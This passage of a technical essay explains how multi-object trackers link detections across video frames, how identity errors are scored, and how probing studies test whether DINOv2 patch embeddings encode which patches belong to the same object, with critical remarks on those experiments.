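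What the pictures show also depends on how the groups are displayed. The network makes several assignments in parallel, and the pictures show one per stage. For the final stage, Song and colleagues merge the 49 clusters with k-means, because showing all of them would be overwhelming. The bird is one region when there are a few merged clusters but breaks into parts when there are more, so whether a viewer sees a whole bird depends partly on the number chosen.

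The main paper's evidence for transparency is a set of example images, all of which the network classified correctly. The ablations remove components and measure average accuracy, which shows that the components help but not that a particular cluster led to a particular classification. A direct test would move the bird's locations to the branch's cluster and check whether the network still classifies the image as "bird". The experiments also don't test whether the network separates instances of the same class, since each image has one class label and two birds could share a cluster without penalty.

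## Associating objects from frame to frame

In video, a system also has to link each object to its earlier appearances. In most trackers, a detector finds the objects in each frame, usually as boxes, and an association step then gives every box an identity number. A track is the series of boxes that share a number. Some trackers compare new boxes with existing tracks by position or appearance, and others use a network that makes the comparison itself and outputs identities directly. These methods leave very different records for inspecting errors, such as when a tracker swaps two people's identity numbers.

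### Predicting each box

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016) introduced SORT, which ignores appearance and uses only the position and size of the boxes. For each track, it stores seven numbers:

x = [u, v, s, r, u̇, v̇, ṡ]

The box's centre is (u, v), its area is s, and its width-to-height ratio is r. The dotted values are changes per frame. The ratio r has no dotted value because SORT treats it as constant.

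Before each new frame, SORT assumes that every object keeps its current velocity. If a car is centred at (100, 50) and moves 6 pixels to the right per frame, its predicted position is (106, 50). If its area is 800 pixels and grows by 20 per frame, the predicted area is 820.

Suppose the detector then finds the car at (109, 50). A Kalman filter combines the prediction and the detection, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. For a single coordinate, the rule is

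new estimate = prediction + K · (detection − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction, and R is the variance of the detection. With P = 6 and R = 3, K is 2/3, and the new estimate is 106 + 2/3 × 3 = 108. The filter also raises its estimate of the car's speed, because the car moved farther than predicted. If no detection matches the track, SORT keeps the prediction without correcting it.

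### Choosing the pairs

Before it can correct a track, SORT has to work out which detection belongs to it. It computes the overlap (IoU) between every predicted box and every detected box. For two tracks and two detections, the result might be:

| | Detection A | Detection B |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Track 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A greedy program takes the largest overlap first. It pairs track 1 with A, leaving track 2 with B, for a total of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The other pairing totals 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. SORT uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total, so track 1 continues with B even though it overlaps more with A. DETR uses the same algorithm during training to match queries with objects.

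The overlap matrix fully explains this choice. Giving A to track 1 would lower the total overlap because track 2 barely overlaps with B. The matrix also shows how close the decision was, since the greedy pairing would have had the higher total if track 2's overlap with A had been below 0.4.

Trackers also reject pairs whose overlap is too small. With a minimum overlap of 0.2, the greedy program would reject its second pair. Track 2 would have no detection, and B would start a new track with a new number. SORT deletes a track as soon as it goes one frame without a detection, so a person who disappears behind a lamp post comes back with a new number.

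### A second chance for weak detections

Detectors give each box a confidence score, and most trackers discard boxes with low scores. This loses many partly hidden people. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, show a person whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as someone else walks in front. Their tracker matches boxes in two rounds:

1. Match the tracks with all detections that score above 0.6.
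2. Match the tracks left over with the low-scoring detections, using overlap alone.
3. Delete low-scoring detections that still match nothing, because they are probably background.
4. Start new tracks from unmatched high-scoring detections, and keep unmatched tracks for 30 frames in case the object returns.

On validation videos of pedestrians, this reduced identity changes from 291 with SORT to 159. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes ByteTrack and its derivatives as central to the best current methods, and *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) covers trackers that match in one, two or four rounds. Each round adds a table to the log, so someone investigating an error also has to know which round a pair was formed in.

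### A full record of a wrong decision

The log can contain the full reason for a match without revealing that the match is wrong. Suppose two people walk towards each other, with boxes 20 pixels wide and equally tall. The left box is centred at 40 and moves right by 10 pixels per frame, while the right box is centred at 50 and moves left by 10. SORT predicts that they will be at 50 and 40 in the next frame, and the detector finds boxes exactly there. Each predicted box has an overlap of 1.0 with its match and 0.33 with the other detected box.

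If the two people passed each other, the identities are correct. But if both stopped, the detector would find boxes at the same two positions, and SORT would swap the identities. The matrix would contain the same perfect overlaps in both cases, so a person checking the result would have to look at the video, where clothing or faces might show which person is which.

Camera movement causes a different error. If the camera turns and shifts the whole image by 40 pixels, a car 40 pixels wide no longer overlaps with its predicted box. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Survey*, correct for this by following background points from one frame to the next to estimate how far the image has moved, turned and changed in scale. They apply the same change to every predicted box. On one video with heavy camera movement, this improved IDF1, an identity score explained below, by 16.2 per cent.

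### Arrows across time

CenterTrack replaces the constant-velocity assumption with a learned prediction. Its network takes the current and previous frames and predicts, for each object, an arrow from its current centre to its previous one. If a car is now at (106, 50) and the arrow is (−6, 0), the program greedily matches the car to the nearest free track around (100, 50). The arrow works like the centre offsets that group pixels within one image, except that it points to an earlier frame.

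CenterPoint does the same for 3D laser scans. It predicts each object's velocity over the ground, so the program can shift the object's position back to where it should have been one scan earlier. If scans are 0.1 seconds apart, the program shifts the position of a car travelling at 10 metres per second back by 1 metre.

Zhang and colleagues describe learned motion as more robust when the camera moves a lot or the frame rate is low, but learned motion doesn't solve the problem of weak detections. When they added their two-round matching to CenterTrack, identity changes fell from 528 to 144.

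Anyone can draw the predicted arrows over a pair of frames. If the tracker swaps two people, the drawing shows whether an arrow pointed to the wrong person or the program matched people incorrectly even though the arrows were right. It doesn't show why the network predicted a wrong arrow.

### Matching by appearance

Position helps little once an object has been hidden for a while. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) therefore adds appearance to SORT. A separate network, trained on a large dataset to recognise the same person in different pictures, turns each detection into a vector. This system, DeepSORT, can follow people through longer occlusions than SORT and changes their identities less often.

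Trackers often compare such vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors when each has length 1. If a track's stored vector is (0.8, 0.6), a detection with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one with (1, 0) scores 0.80. These scores can be put in a matrix, as overlaps are, and the Hungarian algorithm can find the best pairing.

A log can record each score and the two image crops it was computed from. But if the tracker swaps two people, you can't tell from the score whether the network responded to their jackets or to the wall behind them. Pixel embeddings have the same limitation. The overlap between two rectangles is easier to check because anyone can recompute it.

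Which cue works better depends on the video. Zhang and colleagues found that overlap and appearance both worked well in the first matching round on MOT17, a standard dataset of pedestrian videos. Appearance worked much better on BDD100K, a driving dataset with large camera movements and a low frame rate. In the second round, overlap worked better on both datasets because appearance vectors are unreliable for people who are hidden or blurred.

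### Identity inside the network

TrackFormer and MOTR extend DETR's object queries to video. When a query detects a person, the network passes the query's output vector to the next frame as a track query. Whatever the track query detects in that frame gets the same person's number. Zhang and colleagues note that this matching happens implicitly, through attention, without the Hungarian algorithm.

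A developer can log each track query's box, confidence and attention weights. If the query for person 3 switches to person 7, the box may visibly jump, but there is no matrix of competing scores to show how close the decision was. The attention map is only a partial explanation, as it is for a still image. Ma and colleagues point out that such trackers still use explicit, hand-written rules to start and end tracks, based for instance on confidence or a track's age.

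*Multiple Object Tracking as ID Prediction* (2024) introduced MOTIP, which treats association as classification. It attaches an identity vector from a learned dictionary to each past detection of an object. A decoder then uses these labelled histories to predict an identity label for every new detection. The labels are arbitrary, like instance numbers in a photograph.

MOTIP's output is easier to log than a track query. If a detection gets a probability of 0.50 for identity 3 and 0.45 for identity 7, the log shows that the decision was close and that identity 7 was the alternative. It doesn't show which part of either identity's history produced those probabilities, or whether position or appearance mattered more.

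SAM 2 follows an object that a user has marked, for example with a click. It stores encoded versions of recent frames and their masks, along with the frames the user marked. When a new frame arrives, attention layers combine its features with these memories, and a decoder draws the mask. Because SAM 2 handles each object separately, two tracks can end up on the same person, an error that one-to-one assignment prevents.

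A SAM 2 log can contain the masks, their estimated quality and the list of frames in memory. If the mask moves to a similar-looking object nearby, none of this shows which memory caused the change. SAM 2 then stores the wrong mask in memory too, so later frames may match it well and look reliable.

### Counting identity errors

An identity switch occurs when a tracker finds an object and gives it a different number from the one it had the last time it was found. The older score MOTA adds these switches to the missed objects (FN) and false detections (FP), then divides by the number of true boxes:

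MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + switches) / true boxes

Missed objects usually far outnumber identity switches, so MOTA mostly measures detection. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* reports that SORT's MOTA rose from 15.1 to 34.0 per cent when a neural detector replaced an older one, even though identity switches also rose, from 224 to 274.

IDF1 pairs each true track with at most one predicted track for the whole video. Boxes on which a pair agrees count as correct (IDTP). The remaining true boxes are IDFN, and the remaining predicted boxes are IDFP:

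IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed a score that combines separate measures of detection and association. Detection accuracy is the number of correctly detected boxes (TP) divided by all correct, missed and false ones:

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

For association, they take each correctly detected box c and compare its whole true track with its whole predicted track. TPA counts the boxes on which the two tracks agree. FNA counts the other boxes of the true track, and FPA the other boxes of the predicted one. The association accuracy AssA is the average over all correctly detected boxes of

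A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

HOTA = √(DetA · AssA)

A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold. Luiten and colleagues compute HOTA at 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, and average the results. In the next table, two cars are visible for ten frames each and all predicted boxes fit exactly, so the threshold makes no difference.

| Tracking result | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
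|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cars swap numbers after frame 5 for good | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| The cars swap numbers for one frame | 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Numbers are right, but every second box is missing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The one-frame swap counts as four switches, because both cars change numbers and then change back. The permanent swap counts as only two, although it is a far worse error. AssA is correctly lower for the permanent swap, and DetA is 1.00 in both cases because the tracker found every car.

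The separation isn't complete. In the last row, AssA falls to 0.50 without a single wrong identity, because missing boxes also count as parts of the true track that the predicted track fails to cover. Association precision, the average of TPA / (TPA + FPA), can distinguish missing boxes from wrong identities. It is 1.00 when boxes are missing and 0.50 for the permanent swap.

Luiten and colleagues also asked people to judge tracking results and found that HOTA matched their judgments better than MOTA or IDF1 did, especially when the judges were tracking researchers. They recommend choosing among the component scores based on the application. A driving system mainly needs to detect every pedestrian, while sports analysis depends more on keeping players' identities apart.

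### Geometry and learning on the same detections

To compare ways of associating objects, researchers have to give every tracker the same detections. Ma and colleagues ran eight trackers on the output of each of eight detectors. On MOT17, trackers using the same detector differed little, and SORT, which uses only boxes, performed about as well as many later systems. Across their experiments, better detectors brought gains of more than 10 per cent, while better association brought gains of less than 5 per cent.

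This doesn't show that association is nearly solved. Pedestrians in MOT17 mostly walk in straight lines, which suits a constant-velocity model. The eight trackers also all use hand-designed matching, and differ mainly in their motion rules and whether they also use appearance.

The result is very different for dancers, who look alike, often hide one another and change direction quickly. Adžemović (2025), in *Track-Detection Link Prediction for Learned Association in Multi-Object Tracking*, trained a network called TDLP to estimate the probability that a detection continues a track. One version uses only the boxes and their confidence scores. The table compares it with other trackers, all using the same public detector, on DanceTrack, a collection of dance videos.

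| Tracker | Basis for matching | HOTA | AssA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | Boxes, fixed rules | 47.3 | 31.4 | 52.5 |
| OC-SORT | Boxes, fixed rules | 55.1 | 38.0 | 54.9 |
| Deep OC-SORT | Boxes and appearance, fixed rules | 61.3 | 45.8 | 61.5 |
| TDLP, boxes only | Boxes, learned score | 67.8 | 56.1 | 72.7 |
| CAMELTrack | Several cues, learned score | 69.3 | 58.9 | 74.9 |
| TDLP, all cues | Boxes, pose and appearance, learned score | 70.1 | 59.6 | 75.8 |

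OC-SORT and the box-only version of TDLP are the most useful pair to compare because their detection accuracy is similar (80.4 and 82.2). TDLP's association accuracy is 18.1 points higher. ByteTrack's detection accuracy is only 71.6, so part of its deficit comes from which boxes it keeps. The full TDLP leads CAMELTrack by 0.8 HOTA points, which is too little to rank them, since Adžemović's training runs varied by about 1 point. MOTIP scored 67.5 with its own detector, so its result doesn't measure association alone.

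Learned association also did better on BEE24, a collection of videos of bees, which look nearly identical and fly irregularly. With the same detector for all trackers, TDLP reached an AssA of 46.2 using only boxes, compared with 38.3 for ByteTrack and 36.8 for OC-SORT. A learned tracker can therefore rely mainly on geometry, so choosing between geometric and appearance cues is separate from choosing between fixed and learned rules.

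TDLP still produces a matrix of scores and uses the Hungarian algorithm to choose the pairs, so its final choice is as easy to trace as SORT's. A log can show that a detection had a link probability of 0.95 with one track and 0.93 with another. But several transformer layers compute those probabilities, and the other objects in the frame also affect them, so explaining a score requires working out what those layers computed.

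How a network compares a track with a detection also affects tracking accuracy. Adžemović trained a second version that, like many appearance matchers, decides matches by the similarity of learned vectors. With the same box features, it reached a HOTA of 56.7 on DanceTrack validation videos, against 62.1 for link prediction. He argues that vector similarity adds up all the features, so many good matches can outweigh one decisive mismatch, such as a wrong horizontal position. A link predictor can learn to reject a pair because of that one mismatch.

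### Finding out which cue a tracker uses

SORT's designers know which cues it uses because they wrote its matching rule. One way to study which cues a learned tracker uses is to train versions of it with different inputs. Adžemović did this with TDLP on DanceTrack and obtained a HOTA of 61.6 with boxes alone, 58.4 with body pose alone, 40.2 with appearance alone and 65.3 with all three. He attributes the low appearance score partly to a mismatch between how the appearance network and TDLP were trained. Because these scores measure how well each version tracks overall, they can't show which cue the full tracker used when it swapped two particular dancers.

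Another approach is to construct cases that only one cue can resolve. In *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines*, Linsley, Malik and colleagues (2021) made videos of identical dots wandering along smooth curves. One dot starts inside a red marker, and the viewer has to say whether that dot or another one ends up in a blue marker. Appearance can't distinguish the dots, and position alone sometimes fails because two dots can cross and briefly occupy the same place.

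The researchers tested 180 people, who did well above chance in every condition. They also trained several video networks on 20,000 examples with 14 distractor dots. On 32-frame videos, most convolutional networks and a pretrained transformer came within the range of human accuracy. None reached that range with 25 distractors, and their accuracy dropped sharply on 64-frame videos. The networks date from 2021 and had a limited training set, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

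Only InT, a recurrent network that Linsley and colleagues designed, matched people in every condition. When they plotted the activity of its attention units, they saw it follow the target until the target crossed another dot, then split and follow both. Performance fell when they forced the network to attend to fewer objects, which is evidence that it needs this strategy. Its errors also closely matched those of a second group of 90 people, so people may use a similar strategy.

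SORT and ByteTrack commit to one pairing in every frame. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* mentions older methods that delay uncertain decisions, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of objects.

Linsley and colleagues also tested trackers on natural videos, changing how objects looked but not how they moved. They used TransT, which searches each frame for pixels resembling a picture of the target. Its average overlap with the target was 72.3 per cent on normal videos but 40.7 per cent when they inverted the colours of every search frame. With InT added, the scores were 72.2 and 43.1 per cent. Both trackers therefore depend heavily on appearance, although some of the drop may come from poorly fitting boxes around the right object. When they inverted the colours of only random frames, TransT scored 57.5 per cent alone and 62.5 per cent with InT, so the memory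 of earlier frames helped more when the change in appearance was temporary.

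## Decoding the same-object signal in vision transformers

Many vision transformers never learn to output object instances. DINOv2, for example, trains without labels, mainly to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Its patch embeddings might still contain information about which patches lie on the same object. If they do, a researcher would only need a readout to extract the grouping.

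Two earlier methods, LOST and TokenCut, used the similarity between patch embeddings as such a readout. LOST starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others and adds patches similar to it. This assumes that objects take up less of a photograph than background does. TokenCut links patches by similarity and cuts the network in two where the links are weakest. Both were designed mainly to find one prominent object, so they don't show whether the embeddings separate two touching cars. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues also look for objects in the similarities between patches. They argue that the usual attention maps of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, contain stray highlights because they come from a token that summarises the whole image.

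Such methods assume that the embeddings contain object information. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tried to measure this information directly. They froze the network and trained a probe to estimate, from the embeddings x and y of two patches, the probability that both patches lie on the same object, a property they call IsSameObject.

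### Four ways to compare two patches

The probes differ in how they combine x and y, and each form tests a different assumption about how the network stores the signal.

| Probe | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + w·y + b | A weighted sum of features is enough |
| Diagonal quadratic | Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b | The signal sits in particular dimensions of the embedding |
| Low-rank quadratic | xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b | The signal is spread over many dimensions but needs only a few combinations of them |
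| Pointwise | Σ_c p(c)q(c) | The network first labels each patch, and "same object" means "same label" |

In the first three rows, a score above 0 means that "same" is the more likely answer.

A small example shows why the linear probe can't work. Suppose every patch on the left car has the embedding (1, 0) and every patch on the right car has (0, 1). With weights (w₁, w₂) and bias b, two left patches score 2w₁ + b, two right patches score 2w₂ + b, and a mixed pair scores w₁ + w₂ + b. The mixed pair's score is the average of the other two, so if both same-car pairs score above 0, the mixed pair does too. The dot product x·y of the two embeddings is 1 for both same-car pairs and 0 for the mixed pair, so x·y − ½ classifies all three correctly.

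The averaging holds for any embeddings, so the linear probe would fail no matter how the network stored the signal. The fact that quadratic probes outperform it is therefore weak evidence about the network. The linear probe can still do better than chance, for instance by giving high scores to patches of sky, which usually belong to one large region.

Comparing the two quadratic probes is more informative. Suppose the sum of an embedding's two entries is 1 on the left car and −1 on the right car, while their difference is 1 for paint and −1 for glass. Then left paint is (1, 0), left glass is (0, 1) and right paint is (0, −1). The diagonal probe multiplies only matching entries, so both products are 0 whether left paint is paired with left glass or right paint, and no choice of weights can separate the two pairs. The low-rank probe can add each embedding's entries before multiplying, which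 gives 1 for the same-car pair and −1 for the different-car pair.

In general, W₁ reduces each embedding to k numbers, with k much smaller than the embedding's length. W₂ is the same matrix with the signs of some rows flipped, so agreement on some of the k numbers can lower the score for "same". Li and colleagues also trained a full quadratic probe, which places no fixed limit on k but penalises large weights.

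The pointwise probe turns each patch's embedding into a list of probabilities, p for one patch and q for the other, and scores the pair by the dot product of p and q. If p is 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "road", and q is 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With class labels, this probe cannot distinguish two patches of the same car from patches of two different cars. A second version predicts instance numbers instead. Because those numbers are arbitrary, they are matched to the annotated objects during training with the Hungarian algorithm, as in DETR.

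### Accuracy above a baseline of 72.6 per cent

The photographs came from ADE20K, whose annotators outlined the individual objects. DINOv2 divides each 518-by-518-pixel image into a grid of 37 by 37 patches, or 1,369 in all. In each training pass, the researchers drew 64 patches at random from every image, which makes 2,016 pairs per image. They trained separate probes for each layer.

The pairs of patches were not balanced. Most lie on different objects, so a program that always answers "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The table gives each network's best accuracy with the quadratic probe, how far it exceeds that baseline, and what share of the baseline's errors the probe removes. The last column gives the best layer's position, from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

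| Network | Accuracy (%) | Points above baseline | Baseline errors removed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

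ViT-L is the large version of the standard vision transformer. The supervised model learned to name the main object in ImageNet photographs, and MAE learned to reconstruct hidden patches from visible ones. The probe found almost no same-object signal in MAE. Its accuracy was 76.3 per cent, while a single cut-off on the distance between two embeddings, with no other training, reached 77.16 per cent in a separate baseline test.

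The probe's overall accuracy of 90.2 per cent doesn't show how its errors divide between same-object and different-object pairs. Of 1,000 pairs, about 274 lie on the same object, and the probe gets 98 of the 1,000 wrong. If all 98 errors fell on same-object pairs, the probe would miss more than a third of those pairs.

On DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe outperformed every other type of probe from the middle layers onward. Its full version outperformed its diagonal version, so the signal is spread across dimensions rather than confined to a few. The full quadratic probe also outperformed the class probe, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the embeddings encode more than class.

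They similarly conclude from the pointwise identity probe's weaker performance that the network doesn't simply number its objects and compare the numbers. I would put less weight on that result if it were the only one, because the identity probe was trained with a different loss and had only ten object labels to assign.

 The comparison therefore mixes a question about the network with a difference in how the probes were trained.

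Another comparison was meant to show that the quadratic probe does more than detect patches that look alike. It used the cosine similarity of the embeddings and trained only a bias b. Because only 27.4 per cent of pairs are "same", training lowers the bias until a pair counts as "same" only if its cosine is roughly 1 above the average, which few pairs can reach. The printed formula also has a minus sign in front of the similarity, which would give look-alike patches the lower score, but this may be a notation error. The cut-off on embedding distance is a fairer test, and DINOv2-Large scores 13 points above its 77.16 per cent.

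*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, indirectly supports the choice of a quadratic probe. The researchers gave DINOv2-Large images of 18 coloured shapes and tried to decode from its summary token which of 64 combinations of colour and shape were present. A linear probe removed 37.4 per cent of the baseline's errors, a quadratic probe 63.0 per cent, and a deep network with about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe 64.4 per cent. Products of features therefore captured nearly everything that the deep network could find, although the task was to link colours to shapes rather than patches to each other.

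### Which kind of training produces the signal

The order of the last three networks in the table should be treated with caution, because Li and colleagues assigned the same accuracies to different networks in an earlier version of the paper: 84.2 per cent to CLIP, 82.9 to MAE and 76.3 to the supervised network. The abstract on the conference's web page for *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* still includes MAE among the strong networks and describes the supervised ones as markedly weaker.

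The published order is more credible, because even the version with the old table describes a layer-by-layer plot in which MAE stays close to the baseline. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, also found almost no signal in MAE on a different collection of photographs. MAE scored 0.54 and CLIP 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Singal used only one layer and one probe per network and didn't test a supervised network.

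The explanations changed along with the numbers. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues proposed that reconstructing a hidden patch forces MAE to identify which object the patch belongs to, while ImageNet labels reward naming the main object but not grouping. In the published version, they write that class labels still provide useful signals about object identity. Both explanations sound reasonable, so plausibility alone is not a good reason to rely on either. No experiment tested them, and the researchers say that further analysis is needed to understand how training objectives lead to binding.

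The networks also received the photographs in different forms. DINOv2 processed each one whole. To give CLIP the same grid of patches, the researchers enlarged the photograph and cut it into crops of 224 by 224 pixels. If a car was split between two crops, CLIP computed the embeddings of its front without any information from its rear. Some of DINOv2's lead may come from this difference in input rather than from its training.

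### Splitting an embedding in two

To study the signal separately from everything else in an embedding, Li and colleagues assume that the embedding of a patch xₜ is a sum:

h(xₜ) = f(xₜ, c) + b(xₜ)

The feature part f describes properties of the patch, such as its colour and texture, given the rest of the image, c. The binding part b determines which other patches the patch belongs with.

Two identical cars offer a way to isolate b. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be matching patches on the two cars, such as their door handles. They look the same and have nearly the same surroundings, so their feature parts should almost cancel:

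h(Aᵢ) − h(Bᵢ) ≈ b(Aᵢ) − b(Bᵢ)

Li and colleagues took four copies of a red car, aligned them identically to the patch grid, and subtracted the embeddings of car A from those of cars B, C and D, patch by patch. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Along the first three directions, the differences formed three separate clusters, one each for B, C and D. They conclude that the signal occupies a low-dimensional subspace, in which patches of one object have closely aligned binding vectors.

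The clusters don't establish the second part of that conclusion, because they could also form if b contained only a patch's horizontal position. If car A's wheel is at 10 and its door at 14, and car B's are at 40 and 44, the difference between the two wheels is 30, and so is the difference between the two doors. These differences would cluster perfectly even though car A's wheel and door have different values of b. Position is a plausible explanation because identical patches would get identical embeddings without position codes, and the researchers assign any effect of position to b. Repeating the analysis on equally spaced patches of a plain wall would show how much of the clustering comes from position alone.

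Exact copies of an object are rare in photographs, so for ordinary images the researchers use the quadratic probe to define the binding part. They multiply the embedding by the probe's learned matrix W and treat the result, b(x) = h(x)ᵀW, as the part that carries the signal. The split therefore depends on the probe, and b contains any information that helps distinguish same-object pairs from different-object pairs. This includes class, since most pairs of different objects also differ in class. The researchers list their assumption of a clean split as a limitation.

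### Identical cars, layer by layer

A harder test image contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The researchers applied the trained probes at successive layers of DINOv2-Large and mapped which patches each probe grouped together. In early layers, the probes grouped patches by surface appearance, so they put red car patches with patches from the boat's red hull. In the middle layers, they grouped patches by individual object. In later layers, they increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

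In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, the scores for two patches on the same car start around 0.5 and move towards 1 with depth, although some pairs stay near 0 even in deep layers. For patches on different cars, the scores stay near 0 until about layer 12, then drift upwards, and many are close to 1 by the last layer. The network gets better at grouping the patches of each car, but in the later layers it also starts to group the two cars together.

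Li and colleagues think that DINOv2 needs information about position to separate objects that look alike, and later discards it in favour of meaning. They trained further probes to read each patch's coordinates from its embedding, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. That rise fits their account of the last layers, but it explains less well why the two cars began to merge around layer 12, when the coordinates were still much easier to read.

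The probe reaches its best accuracy on ADE20K, 90.2 per cent, at layer 18, after the identical cars have started to merge. Accuracy can still peak there because exact copies make up a tiny share of the pairs in ordinary photographs, and class is a useful cue for most other pairs. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the embeddings separate two instances that look the same. In one photograph with more natural variation, the layer-18 probe separates overlapping deer and joins the disconnected visible regions of a single deer.

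### A weak link with attention

A probe can find information that no later layer uses. Attention would be a natural place for the network to use this signal, because attention also compares patches by multiplying their embeddings. Li and colleagues therefore took the image with two cars and a boat and compared the probe's score for each pair of patches at one layer with the attention weight between the same patches at the next layer.

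In two middle layers, the correlations between attention and the score were 0.163 and 0.201, so a linear relationship with the score accounts for about 3 and 4 per cent of the variation in attention. Both correlations are statistically significant, but with more than a million pairs of patches in one image, even very weak correlations can be significant. There was hardly any correlation in early layers. In later layers, some pairs with low scores received a lot of attention, possibly because the network reuses background patches for internal computations.

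The researchers expected a modest correlation because attention has many functions, and they conclude that the network uses the signal to direct attention. That doesn't follow from the correlation, because patches with similar features may get both a high probe score and a high attention weight even if nothing in the attention layer depends on whether they share an object.

### Shuffling and replacing the binding part

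Changing the binding part is a more direct test. The researchers did this at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large and let the remaining layers run. In one experiment they shuffled the binding parts among an image's patches, so that a patch on a car might receive the binding part of a patch of road. In the other they used the annotators' masks to move each patch's binding part towards the average for its object:

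b̃ᵢ = (1 − α) · (object's average b) + α · bᵢ

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 gives every patch of an object the same binding part. Separate linear readouts for semantic and instance segmentation were retrained for each condition. The segmentation scores are mean IoU in per cent. The DINO loss, for which higher is worse, is the part of the original training objective that compares outputs for different crops.

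| Binding part at layer 18 | Semantic mIoU | Instance mIoU | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Halfway to the true average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Replaced by the true average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Full shuffling lowers instance mIoU by 6.95 points, a fifth of the original score, and semantic mIoU by 4.94 points, about a ninth. The larger loss on instances is consistent with b mainly holding grouping information. But semantic segmentation doesn't require telling one car from another, so the drop there suggests that shuffling also removed information about class, or about something else that both tasks need.

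The main gap is the lack of a control. Scrambling part of any trained network's activity is likely to make it do worse, whatever that part encodes. To show that the binding subspace matters more than others, the researchers would have to shuffle a random subspace of the same size, preferably one with as much variation, and find less damage. The appendix describes the layer, the readouts and the loss in some detail but reports no such control. The rise in the DINO loss from 0.6182 to 0.6749 therefore shows that the scrambled activity mattered to the network's objective, but not that the grouping information in it did.

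Replacing the binding part with the true average improved instance mIoU by 1.88 points, so its effect is harder to attribute to general damage. It also lowered semantic mIoU slightly below its original value, so it didn't improve the embeddings for every task. However, the averages come from the annotators' masks and therefore contain part of the answer. The gain shows that a retrained readout can use correct grouping information when it is supplied, but not that the network was already relying on its own grouping information.

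Li and colleagues describe the signal in their abstract as actively guiding attention, but they state that they have not established that object binding affects performance on later tasks. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that their probes may pick up information that the model's normal computations can't access. A sharper experiment would give a few patches on one car the binding part of its identical neighbour, leave the network and readout unchanged, and check whether the readout assigns those patches to the neighbour's mask.

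## What the same-object signal tracks

A probe that correctly classifies nine out of ten pairs of patches may be detecting object identity or something that usually accompanies it. Two patches of one car tend to be close together, look alike and have the same class, so a probe could score well using distance, appearance or class alone. In a single-author preprint, Singal tried to measure how much of the signal these cues explain.

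### Distance with size held fixed

Singal probed DINOv2-Large and its successor DINOv3-Large on photographs from ADE20K and repeated the main measurement on COCO. Half of the training pairs were same-object and half were different-object, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right on only half of them.

Only a large object has room for two distant patches, so size and distance are easily confused. To separate them, Singal sorted the objects into size bands and varied the distance within each band. Three kinds of probe took the measurements:

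- The bilinear probe, xᵀWy + b, is the full quadratic probe that Li and colleagues used.
- The "linear" probe, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b, is linear only in the products of matching entries. Li and colleagues call the same formula diagonal quadratic.
- A small two-layer network receives those products and the absolute differences |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

With all three, the probability of "same" for two patches of one object fell as the distance between them increased. The table gives this probability for an early layer of DINOv3, with sizes and distances in patches.

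| Distance apart | Object of 8–16 | Object of 16–32 | Object of 32–64 | Object of 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The columns are nearly identical, so distance matters much more than size. The bottom row is less reliable than the others because an object of at most 16 patches can contain two patches 15 apart only if it is a thin line or is split into separate pieces.

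Singal fits the fall with the formula

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

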